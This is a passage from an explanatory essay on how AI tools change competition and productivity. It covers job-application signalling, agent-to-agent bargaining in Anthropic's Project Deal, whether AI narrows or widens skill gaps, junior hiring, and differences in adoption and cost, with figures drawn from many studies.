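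The problem is probably worse outside freelance platforms. A school-leaver applying for her first job has no reviews, and an employer who no longer trusts her letter has to judge her by something else. When price can't determine who gets something valuable, other rules do. Kessler's examples in Fortune (2026) include a university applicant with an alumnus to vouch for her. If employers come to rely more on such recommendations, AI writing tools will have helped people with connections, including those who never use the tools.

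### When the standard rises instead

On Freelancer.com, tailored letters lost much of their value as a signal. In other contests, applicants can keep a signal informative by producing more of it. Vaccari (2026) finds in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* that AI can leave people in such contests worse off, even when employers still learn exactly who is able.

Suppose an applicant would work up to 10 hours to have an employer see her as strong. Each unit of quality in her work sample takes a strong applicant 1 hour and a weak applicant 2. A sample of just over 5 units is convincing, because a weak applicant would need more than 10 hours to match it. The strong applicant needs about 5.

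AI now cuts the cost of a unit to 0.4 for strong applicants and 0.5 for weak ones. A weak applicant can produce 20 units for 10, so a strong applicant must produce slightly more than 20 to stand out, at a cost of about 8. The same recognition costs her 3 more than before, even though each unit costs everyone less, because AI has raised her unit cost relative to a weak applicant's from a half to four fifths.

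Part of the 8 may go to an AI company in fees. Vaccari shows that the company can profit from making its tool better for weaker applicants, because stronger ones must then buy more assistance to stay ahead.

Cover letters lost their value when AI arrived, perhaps because a letter can be tailored only so far, but a research record has no such limit. Graduates who want a place on a leading doctoral programme in economics often first work for about two years as a professor's research assistant. They accept less pay than they could earn elsewhere because they hope for a strong recommendation. Wang models this market, with AI raising the assistants' output but not the number of doctoral places.

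If 200 assistants with strong recommendations compete for 100 places, each has an even chance. If AI helps 400 earn recommendations of that standard, the chance falls to one in four. An assistant who would have had a strong recommendation without AI must then do more to keep her even chance. Wang cites economics publishing before AI as a precedent. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions to the five leading journals nearly doubled while the number of articles they published fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15 to 6 per cent, and the average paper became nearly three times as long.

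In the model, the average assistant's chance of a place stays the same if the numbers of assistants and places don't change, because the assistants who newly earn strong recommendations gain what the others lose. Assistants as a group become worse off only if they work harder to keep up or if more people join the contest. Wang thinks both are possible. Professors who want as many papers as possible would automate routine tasks and take on more assistants, with less mentoring for each. Those who want a few important papers would use AI to strengthen a small team.

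AI also makes recommendations less reliable. Wang calls it "effort laundering" when a research assistant has AI write a polished literature review and passes it off as the product of hard thought. A professor who sees only the finished review can't honestly vouch for the thinking behind it. In Wang's model, the remedies are for professors to follow how assistants work, for assistants to disclose their use of AI, and for someone to question assistants in person or repeat part of their analysis.

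Research also has readers, who benefit if AI helps assistants produce better studies but not if it only makes papers longer.

### Live tests and trial contracts

Employers can replace cover letters with something harder to fake. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin proposes live conversations and perhaps live tests, mainly for more valuable jobs. She also suggests trial contracts, where a worker does the first 10 per cent of a job before the employer commits to the rest.

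These methods work for the same reason that letters used to. In the example above, suppose that a supervised trial takes a weak applicant 10 units of effort and a strong one only 2. Strong applicants could then prove their ability with about 2 units of effort, compared with 8 for the AI-assisted work sample and 5 for the sample before AI. Vaccari makes a similar assumption about supervised work, and in the model's least-effort separating outcome, applicants use as much of it as employers can handle before turning to written output.

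Employers don't have time to test every applicant. Galdin says that employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Spending ten minutes on each would take ten hours, which is too long for a $100 job. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers will pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher, so it may be worth testing two or three people but not 60. The employer must still choose whom to test, and if she chooses by reviews, newcomers won't be tested.

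Trial contracts could ease that problem by limiting how much an employer risks on an unknown worker. If the trial covers the first 10 per cent of a $200 job, it costs her $20. She could give one trial to an established worker and another to a newcomer drawn at random from those who meet the basic requirements. The platform could share the cost, since it benefits from having more workers with a track record. Galdin's other suggestion, an AI tool that highlights workers who have completed many similar jobs, is cheaper but would help established workers even more.

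A test should also resemble the job. If a programmer will use AI at work, a test that forbids AI measures the wrong skill, and the employer would do better to watch her use it on an unfamiliar problem.

Vaccari warns that more verification can leave employers less informed. In his model, a monopoly AI provider may respond to more verification by changing its prices so that it serves weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and both groups then submit the same signals. This seems unlikely for a provider of a general chatbot, because the chatbot's price hardly depends on how one group of employers screens applicants. It is more plausible for a company that sells only software for job applications.

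None of these methods creates a job opening, so when one applicant gets a job through a live test, another still misses out. But the employer gets someone who can do the work, and that benefit is not positional.

### Bargaining through AI agents

People who haggle over a price compete directly with each other, and AI agents can now do the haggling for them. The AI company Anthropic tried this in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their Claude agents then advertised, negotiated and closed deals with one another without consulting the employees.

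Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same people and goods. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning its participants later exchanged the goods.

Anthropic compared prices for the same item in different markets and estimates that an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was only $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and for $65 when Opus was.

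The price advantage is purely positional. Take someone who sells one item and buys another. If she alone switches from Haiku to Opus, she gains $2.68 on the sale and $2.45 on the purchase, or $5.13 in total. If everyone switches, the sellers' and buyers' advantages nearly cancel, and the price of each item rises by 23 cents. She then gains 23 cents on the sale and loses 23 cents on the purchase, so her net gain is zero.

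That sum is right only if an Opus seller has the same effect on the price whichever model is buying. The blogger dgallitelli took the average prices in the mixed markets from the study's technical appendix, and they seem to suggest that Opus sellers did best against Haiku buyers.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
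| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

But the pairs traded different goods, so these averages are a poor way to compare them. They also show Haiku sellers getting slightly more than Opus sellers from Opus buyers, but Anthropic found the opposite when it compared the same items. A higher price gives the seller exactly as much extra money as it takes from the buyer.

### Whether stronger agents made more trades

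In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Their agents may have found trades that Haiku would have missed, which would be an absolute gain because a trade normally benefits both sides, or they may just have reached the same bargains first.

If Opus found additional trades, the all-Opus markets should have had more deals than the mixed ones. The agents closed 782 deals across the four markets. The table shows 364 in the two mixed markets, which leaves 418 in the two all-Opus markets. That is an average of 209 deals in an all-Opus market and 182 in a mixed one, a difference of 15 per cent.

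This looks like an absolute gain, but the evidence is weak. The real market had 186 deals, so the other all-Opus market must have had 232. These two markets had the same people, goods and models, yet they differed by 46 deals, more than the gap of 27 between the averages. Anthropic also didn't run a market in which everyone had Haiku, so the experiment didn't directly measure what people gain when everyone switches to Opus.

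If the number of deals rises steadily with the proportion of people who have Opus, an all-Haiku market would have had about 155 deals, 54 fewer than the all-Opus average. Each deal involves two people, so switching everyone from Haiku to Opus would give each of the 69 participants about 1.6 more deals on average. Opus users made two extra deals in the mixed markets, so a rough estimate of the positional share of their advantage is 0.24. Using only the real market as the all-Opus condition raises the estimate to 0.89, and using only the other all-Opus market makes it negative. Settling the question would require several more markets of each kind.

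Making more deals is also not always better. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Participants were still broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

### Losing without noticing

People with the weaker agent got worse deals but didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

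Someone who sees that her bike sold for $38 can't tell that another agent would have got $65. The participants may also not have cared much about a few dollars, particularly when the company had given them $100 to spend. The survey compared only 28 people, so it could have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

Participants couldn't make up for a weaker agent by giving it tougher instructions. Those who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less when they bought. They sold items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that was because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

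The participants were volunteers from one company, trading second-hand goods with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic was studying its own models, and dgallitelli notes that it neither registered its analysis in advance nor released the data. Because the agents were assigned at random, the comparison between Opus and Haiku is fairly convincing for this market, but it is much weaker evidence about markets where a company's agent bargains with a stranger's.

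Other studies suggest that the more powerful model does not always win. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained. Buyers' agents closed fewer deals when the seller had a monopoly, so each side's alternatives matter as well as its skill. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a fairly small model trained to bargain reached a deal with a stubborn seller 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the much more capable GPT-5.4. The small model also captured nearly four times as much of the available savings for the buyer.

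So giving everyone the same general-purpose model might not make bargaining equal. A retailer that negotiates a million sales a year can afford to train a specialist agent, but a customer buying one refrigerator can't. She also can't rerun the sale with a different agent to find out what she lost. A marketplace that handles many similar sales could make that comparison for her by publishing the average price each kind of agent gets for the same goods.

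## How AI changes output at different skill levels

AI should be most likely to produce absolute gains once people are at work, because a program that works or a cancer caught early can make people better off at nobody's expense, while a better cover letter doesn't create a job. Workers still compete for pay, promotion and jobs, so it matters whose output rises most as well as whether the total rises. The first experiments mostly found that AI helped weaker workers catch up, but several later studies have found the opposite.

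### Additive and multiplicative gains

Suppose a novice makes 4 units a day and an expert makes 10. If an AI tool gives everyone 3 extra units, an additive gain, they make 7 and 13. The ratio of the expert's output to the novice's falls from 2.5 to about 1.9, but the gap between them stays at 6 units. If the tool instead multiplies everyone's output by 1.5, a multiplicative gain, they make 6 and 15. The ratio stays at 2.5 and the gap widens to 9 units.

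Many tools fall in between. If a tool raises the novice's output by 50 per cent and the expert's by 25 per cent, the novice goes from 4 to 6 and the expert from 10 to 12.5. The ratio of their outputs falls from 2.5 to about 2.1, but the gap grows from 6 to 6.5, so whether AI narrows or widens inequality depends on the measure. Because the expert starts with 2.5 times as much, the gap shrinks only if the novice's percentage gain is more than 2.5 times the expert's.

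| | Novice | Expert | Ratio | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 6 | 14 |
| AI adds 3 to each | 7 | 13 | 1.9 | 6 | 20 |
| AI multiplies both by 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 9 | 21 |
| AI adds 50% to the novice's output and 25% to the expert's | 6 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 18.5 |

The right measure depends on how output is rewarded. If an employer pays $20 a unit, the expert's daily lead over the novice grows from $120 without AI to $130 in the last row, so the novice falls further behind. If the two compete for a bonus and each one's chance of winning equals their share of total output, as in the ten-person contest, the ratio matters, and the novice's chance rises from 29 to 32 per cent. If the bonus always goes to whoever makes more, the expert wins in every row.

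The answer can also depend on which groups a researcher compares. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, point out that a crane lets a weak person lift nearly as much as a strong one, while a hammer is more useful to a strong person. Computers seem to have had both effects. In British data on people born between 1940 and 1984, graduates became more productive relative to people of similar cognitive ability who had not gone to college. But among people with the same education, those with less cognitive ability caught up. Much else changed over those decades, so computers may not explain all of either trend.

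### The first experiments

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas summarises many studies of AI at work. Most of the early ones found that AI helped novices more than experienced workers. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group worked 0.8 standard deviations faster than the others. Graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated the group's work 0.4 standard deviations higher, and the weakest writers improved most.

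*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the United Nations' International Labour Organization, cautions that much of the time saved in such experiments may come from people pasting in the AI's text with few changes. If so, the gap narrowed partly because participants at all skill levels submitted press releases written largely by ChatGPT.

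Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied real work over a longer period. A large software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant at different times, and the researchers followed 5,172 of them. On average, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 per cent, while the most skilled hardly gained at all and sometimes gave slightly worse answers, so the difference between them narrowed by either measure. The assistant found patterns in past conversations, so it could pass on to newcomers what the best agents had learned from experience.

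An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) studied 640 small-business owners, giving some an assistant based on GPT-4 over WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. They found no significant average effect on revenue or profit over five months. But businesses that had already been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those that had been struggling did 8 to 10 per cent worse. A strong shop earning 100 and a weak one earning 50 would then earn about 115 and 46, which widens both the ratio and the gap between them.

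AI can also make skilled people's work worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2026, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on developing a new product, and those with AI completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced better results. The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84 per cent reached the correct answer, compared with 71 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also received a short guide to writing prompts.

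The consultants with AI nevertheless scored higher for coherence on that problem, and those with the guide scored highest. Current models might well solve it, but fluent wrong answers are still hard to recognise.

### Recent studies

In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) looked beyond a single company or profession. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, to solve a business problem with or without an AI assistant. Without AI, more educated participants scored 0.548 SD higher than less educated ones. With AI, the difference was 0.139 SD, so AI closed about three quarters of the gap.

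AI improved the performance of less educated people by 1.242 SD and that of more educated people by 0.834 SD. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. Most of the gap between the groups remained in a later exercise without AI, so AI had improved people's answers much more than it had taught them to reach better answers themselves.

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI lets people do somebody else's job. In the experiment, 78 employees of IG Group, a British trading company, planned and wrote articles about investing. Twelve were web analysts, who normally write such articles. The others were 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers.

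*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists planned articles about equally well with AI, with average scores between 4.05 and 4.18 out of 5. When they wrote the articles, the web analysts scored 3.96, the marketing specialists 3.92 and the technology specialists only 3.42. There were so few web analysts that the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them and the marketing specialists. AI also reduced the average time for both stages from two and a half hours to 45 minutes.

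In programming, some of the largest studies disagree about who gains. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 per cent of the functions (small blocks of code) that American developers contributed in the language Python. Comparing the same developers over time, the researchers estimate that this much AI use raised output by 3.6 per cent. Senior developers gained 6.2 per cent, while developers early in their careers had no significant gain, even though they used AI more.

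Kevin Cui, Mert Demirer and other economists (2025) had found the reverse, with junior developers gaining most, in three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. AI raised the number of completed pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project, by 26 per cent. The trials are better evidence of cause and effect than the GitHub study. The GitHub study covers far more people and measures how much each one used AI, but it counts only public Python projects and doesn't assess the quality of the code.

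More recent tools can carry out whole tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude read each session and rated the user's command of the task from novice to expert. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her program had to apply. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it.

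Anthropic could verify success, for example because the code passed its tests, in 15 per cent of novices' sessions and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by people rated intermediate or higher. The difference looks much smaller if partial success counts too, at 77 per cent for novices and 91 to 92 per cent for the others. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. In sessions that produced code, professional programmers achieved verified success only slightly more often than people in other occupations, at 34 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

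These figures show who succeeds with AI, but they don't show who gains most from it, because experts would also do better than novices without AI. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same conversations, so a user may look more expert when a session is going well. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, but that doesn't remove this problem.

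### Choosing the task and checking the result

Imas suggests in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that the results conflict because AI tends to narrow differences when an experimenter or employer chooses a suitable task and makes sure people use the tool, whereas people with better judgement gain more when users choose for themselves. Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to help most when users can ask the right questions and check the answers.

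The same tool could have either effect. Suppose, for example, that a correct AI answer is worth 10 to a novice but only 4 to an expert, who could have done most of the work herself. Either of them loses 20 by acting on an error and nothing by catching it. The novice catches one error in ten and the expert nine in ten.

On an easy task, where the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the novice gains 8.6 on average and the expert 3.7. On a hard task, where it is right 60 per cent of the time, the expert gains 1.6 but the novice loses 1.2. AI therefore helps the novice catch up when both are given easy tasks, but he falls further behind if he chooses hard ones.

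That is close to what happened in Kenya. According to Imas, the assistant gave strong and weak business owners similar advice, but the weak ones asked about harder and more open-ended problems, where the advice was less useful. Support agents don't choose their problems, and a customer's next message often shows whether an answer worked. At IG Group everyone had the same assignment, but the technology specialists knew less about what makes a good article. The consultants who got the business problem wrong were highly skilled and hadn't chosen it either. Assigning a task therefore helps little if the AI is likely to be wrong and its users can't tell.

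Merola and colleagues, who draw on a wider range of studies, also conclude that AI tends to narrow gaps in simple tasks and can widen them in complex ones, particularly when users can't judge its output.

The explanation works less well for programming. A company usually assigns work to junior developers and has colleagues review it, while contributors to public projects have more freedom. This difference might explain why juniors gained in the company trials but not on GitHub. But when Google evaluated its own coding tools, also at a company, its more experienced developers gained most. Experience may have helped them verify what the AI wrote, but it should have helped developers at Microsoft in the same way.

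Even people who can check an AI's work don't always benefit from using it. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. These developers could probably judge the AI's code better than almost anyone, but checking takes time, and they could have written much of the code quickly themselves. The sample was small and the tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how fast such developers work with AI today, but it is a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

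Telemarketing is another exception. In a study that Merola and colleagues describe, AI found potential customers and people then tried to persuade them. The better salespeople gained, while the weaker ones could end up worse off because they got more of the difficult cases. Nobody had to choose a task or check an answer. AI's effect on a particular job can therefore also depend on what work it leaves to people and which of them can do it.

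### Whether total output rises

A gain at work is absolute only if the extra output is useful to somebody and doesn't just replace what another person would have supplied. Breast-cancer screening is a clear example. A Swedish trial that Imas summarises randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with help from AI. With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. Fewer cancers came to light between screenings (82 compared with 93), which suggests that at least some of the additional detections mattered.

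Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 100,000 software engineers at about 500 companies, which had bought licences for the AI coding tools GitHub Copilot or Cursor at different times. Imas reports that coding activity rose by 8.5 per cent and engineers finished tasks 8.7 per cent faster, with no measurable loss of quality. Eighteen months after a company bought the tools, only about half its engineers had started using them, so the effect on those who did may be larger.

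Across all the companies, faster coding did not lead to significantly more output. But companies whose main product is software did produce more, and may have hired more people. Companies that use software internally, such as a bank updating its trading platform, did neither. This difference makes sense if a software company can sell extra features while a bank needs only so much work on its platform. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, adds that coding often isn't what delays a project, and that engineers may use the time they save for testing or more thorough reviews.

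Even the software companies' extra output isn't necessarily an absolute gain, because some of it may only have taken customers from competitors. Measuring that would require data on competitors' sales and on how much customers benefited.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured developers' output at several stages, from writing code to releasing it. They compared developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. They estimate that the cumulative effect of using the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, is about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but only 1.5 times as many projects worked on and 1.3 times as many releases.

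Demirer and his coauthors argue that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and that AI has sped up these steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated work and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two are equally important and each starts at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that

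output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 per cent. The researchers' own model has more stages, but it also has a limit on how much output can rise. That limit would be higher if AI became better at reviewing code or wrote code that needed less review.

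Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose at three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise at any. For developers, this resembles a contest for a fixed prize, with more apps dividing the same early attention. Users could still benefit if they found apps that suited them better, but a growing proportion of new apps attracted hardly any users. Good apps may take longer than three months to attract users, and the data don't cover software that companies write for themselves.

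Books may be a more encouraging case. Imas describes research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, which found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Each month's top 1,000 books in a category got better, but the top 100 did not. The researchers estimate that readers could eventually gain 25 to 50 per cent more value from the market. Authors may find it harder to attract readers in a crowded market, even though readers have more good books to choose from.

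Science could face a bottleneck like the one in software. If AI helps researchers think of hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the backlog of untested hypotheses will grow. A larger backlog could help if it lets scientists choose better hypotheses to test, but other people benefit only when tests show which ones are true.

Across whole economies, workers report modest time savings. Merola and colleagues cite a survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea, where just over half used AI at work and saved 3.8 per cent of their active working time. That comes to 1.4 per cent of all working hours, the same as in an American survey. The Korean workers did not generally produce more, and took some of the saved time as leisure on the job. This too is an absolute gain, since one worker's extra leisure doesn't reduce anyone else's, but it may disappear if employers notice and raise their targets.

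Danish records linked to surveys of 25,000 workers show no effect of AI on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, more than 80 per cent reported that AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. These surveys mostly describe work before agents became common.

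Imas argued in March 2026 that revised American data were beginning to show gains from AI, with output per hour in most of the private sector growing by 2.8 per cent in a year. Other things also affect national productivity, so this is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, but it is some evidence that gains on individual tasks sometimes reach the wider economy.

### Entry-level jobs

A tool can raise novices' output by a larger percentage than experts' and still put some novices out of work. Suppose a firm employs one expert who makes 10 units and three novices who make 4 each, 22 in total. AI then adds 3 units to each person's output. If the firm can sell only 22 units, it needs only the expert and two novices, who together can make 27. Each remaining novice can now make about 54% as much as the expert, up from 40%, but the third novice is out of work. If the firm can sell everything it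 makes, it can keep all four and produce 34 units.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, from 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub to manage code. A simple comparison suggests that companies employed 1.8 per cent more software engineers after adopting Copilot, but those companies had already been growing. Raymond and Dillon therefore used each company's scheduled date for reviewing its GitHub contract, set before Copilot went on sale to large companies. GitHub could use a review to sell Copilot, so companies with earlier reviews tended to adopt it earlier.

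A contract review raised the share of companies using Copilot by 19 percentage points within a year and reduced technical hiring by about 8 per cent. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole reduction came from the roughly one in five companies that adopted it because of a review, and technical hiring at those companies fell by about 36 per cent. The estimated fall for junior software engineers is 45 per cent.

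Both estimates are very imprecise, with plausible ranges of 3 to 65 per cent for all technical hiring and 1 to 85 per cent for junior engineers. Hiring did not detectably change for systems and infrastructure jobs, which involve less coding. This supports the idea that Copilot was responsible. Raymond and Dillon also found no detectable increase in departures or fall in technical headcount after a year. The companies seem to have left some vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone, and the people they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. Only about a quarter of the companies were in information technology, so most were probably more like Chen and Stratton's bank than a company that sells software.

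Studies of the wider labour market have produced mixed results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. But Merola and colleagues report objections that the decline began before ChatGPT's launch and coincided with rising interest rates, which hit some of the same industries. A British study found that firms with more exposure to AI cut junior jobs, though it relied on LinkedIn profiles, which overrepresent professionals. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire differently, even for early-career workers.

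Raymond and Dillon's approach largely avoids the objection about interest rates, because it compares companies with earlier reviews to companies with later ones over the same months. Their result makes it fairly credible that junior hiring fell at some large companies, but it doesn't show that young people have fewer jobs overall.

Fewer junior jobs could also mean fewer experts later, because people often learn to check work by doing that work themselves. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and were not significantly faster at the task. The two groups differed most in how well they found errors in code. Engineers who used AI to explain ideas, instead of having it write everything, learned about as much as those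 without it. A company that still hires juniors can encourage them to use AI this way.

A graduate can't count on finding such a company. If an employer cuts its junior openings from 20 to 11, learning to use AI well may help her get one of the 11, but another applicant will then miss out. The skill will make her more productive once she has the job, but its value in getting her hired is largely positional.

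## Who has the strongest AI and how long a lead lasts

Learning to use AI helps a graduate beat other applicants only while some of them haven't learned it. The value of such an advantage therefore depends on how many rivals lack it and how soon they catch up.

People may not get the full benefit of AI for four reasons. They may not have permission to use a model, because their employer bans it, a government has withdrawn it or its maker offers it only to selected customers. They may be unable to afford heavy use of the best model. They may not have had enough practice to use it well. Or their employer may give them no encouragement, training or time to learn. Lack of practice takes longer to fix than a ban, which a company can lift in an afternoon.

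### Who uses AI

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official pay records. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations about a year after ChatGPT's launch. It found that 41 per cent had used ChatGPT for work, and the share ranged from 65 per cent of marketing professionals to 12 per cent of financial advisers.

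Younger and less experienced workers were more likely to have used ChatGPT. But among people of similar age and experience in the same occupation, someone who earned twice as much was about 6 percentage points more likely to have used it. Women were 16 points less likely to have used it than men in the same occupation, and 12 points less likely than men doing the same tasks at the same workplace. Imas describes a study of 595 business students in Norway in which women were more likely to regard using AI as cheating and to give up when it failed at the first attempt. The gap in use between men and women disappeared once the researchers controlled for those attitudes.

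Many workers who knew that ChatGPT could help them still didn't use it. Among those who thought it could halve the time a task took, only 23 per cent planned to use it within two weeks. Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT would save them, but this did not change how much they used it. Workers mostly said that their employers' restrictions and their own need for training kept them from using it.

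Employers had become much keener on AI chatbots by late 2024. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a survey of about 25,000 workers, in which 43 per cent had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots and only 6 per cent had employers who banned it. With encouragement, a typical worker had an 83 per cent chance of having used one, compared with 47 per cent without it. Daily use was 21 per cent with encouragement and 8 per cent without. Encouragement was also associated with a smaller gap between men and women, 5 points instead of 12.

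Employers did not decide at random whether to encourage AI, and some may have encouraged it because their staff were already enthusiastic. But the results held when the researchers allowed for firms' age, size and productivity and for workers' tasks. Encouragement itself therefore probably matters, though its effect may be smaller than these differences. The researchers estimate that only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings, which helps explain why Danish records show no effect on pay.

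Differences between countries are also large. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) adds up Claude use per working-age person across countries and finds that the top 20 account for 48 per cent of the total, up from 45 per cent three months earlier. Use is highest in rich countries such as Israel, Singapore and the United States. Within the United States, the share of the ten states with the highest use fell from 40 to 38 per cent, but Anthropic now expects states to take five to nine years to reach roughly equal use, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. These figures cover only Claude, so they miss people in poorer countries who use another company's free chatbot or an open-weight model.

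### Whether practice makes users better

Anthropic also compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, and was about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the user's country.

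The longer-standing users may have learned how to get better results. They were more likely to go back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand over the whole task, a habit people could pick up with practice. But early adopters may also have been more technical to begin with, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before Anthropic took its sample.

Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up and each has the same number of conversations. Half of them succeed 74 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent, so the average is 62 per cent. If half of the less successful group leave within six months, the average for the 75 people who remain is 66 per cent. Nobody has improved, but the remaining users are 4 points ahead of a new group of 100.

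Anthropic's controls don't remove this effect, because people can differ in skill even when they bring the same task to the same model. A better study would follow people from the day they sign up and record who leaves. Practice probably makes some difference, but the present figures can't show how much of the 4 points it explains.

Even if practice explains the whole gap between experienced users and newcomers, newcomers could probably close most of it by practising too. Better models may also make some of the experienced users' skills unnecessary. The gap would matter more if experienced users kept improving as fast as newcomers, or if people had to prove their skill to get a job where they could practise.

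### What heavy use costs

Most people who can afford a subscription can use one of the strongest models. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans (Linford, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, 2026). But subscriptions have quotas, and developers who build the model into their own software pay for each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. At that price, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs about 5 cents.

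Long tasks cost far more. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites independent tests in which the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Ten such tasks a day would cost about $265. A law firm might pay that to save many hours of a lawyer's time, but few students could afford it. Customers can also pay double for a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast, which could help in a contest where the first good answer wins.

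For everyday work, the most expensive model, Fable 5.2, offers little advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks it is not much better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise say that its price isn't justified for many tasks. An applicant who wants a polished cover letter therefore loses little by using a cheaper model, but the choice may matter a lot to a company that wants an agent to rebuild its software.

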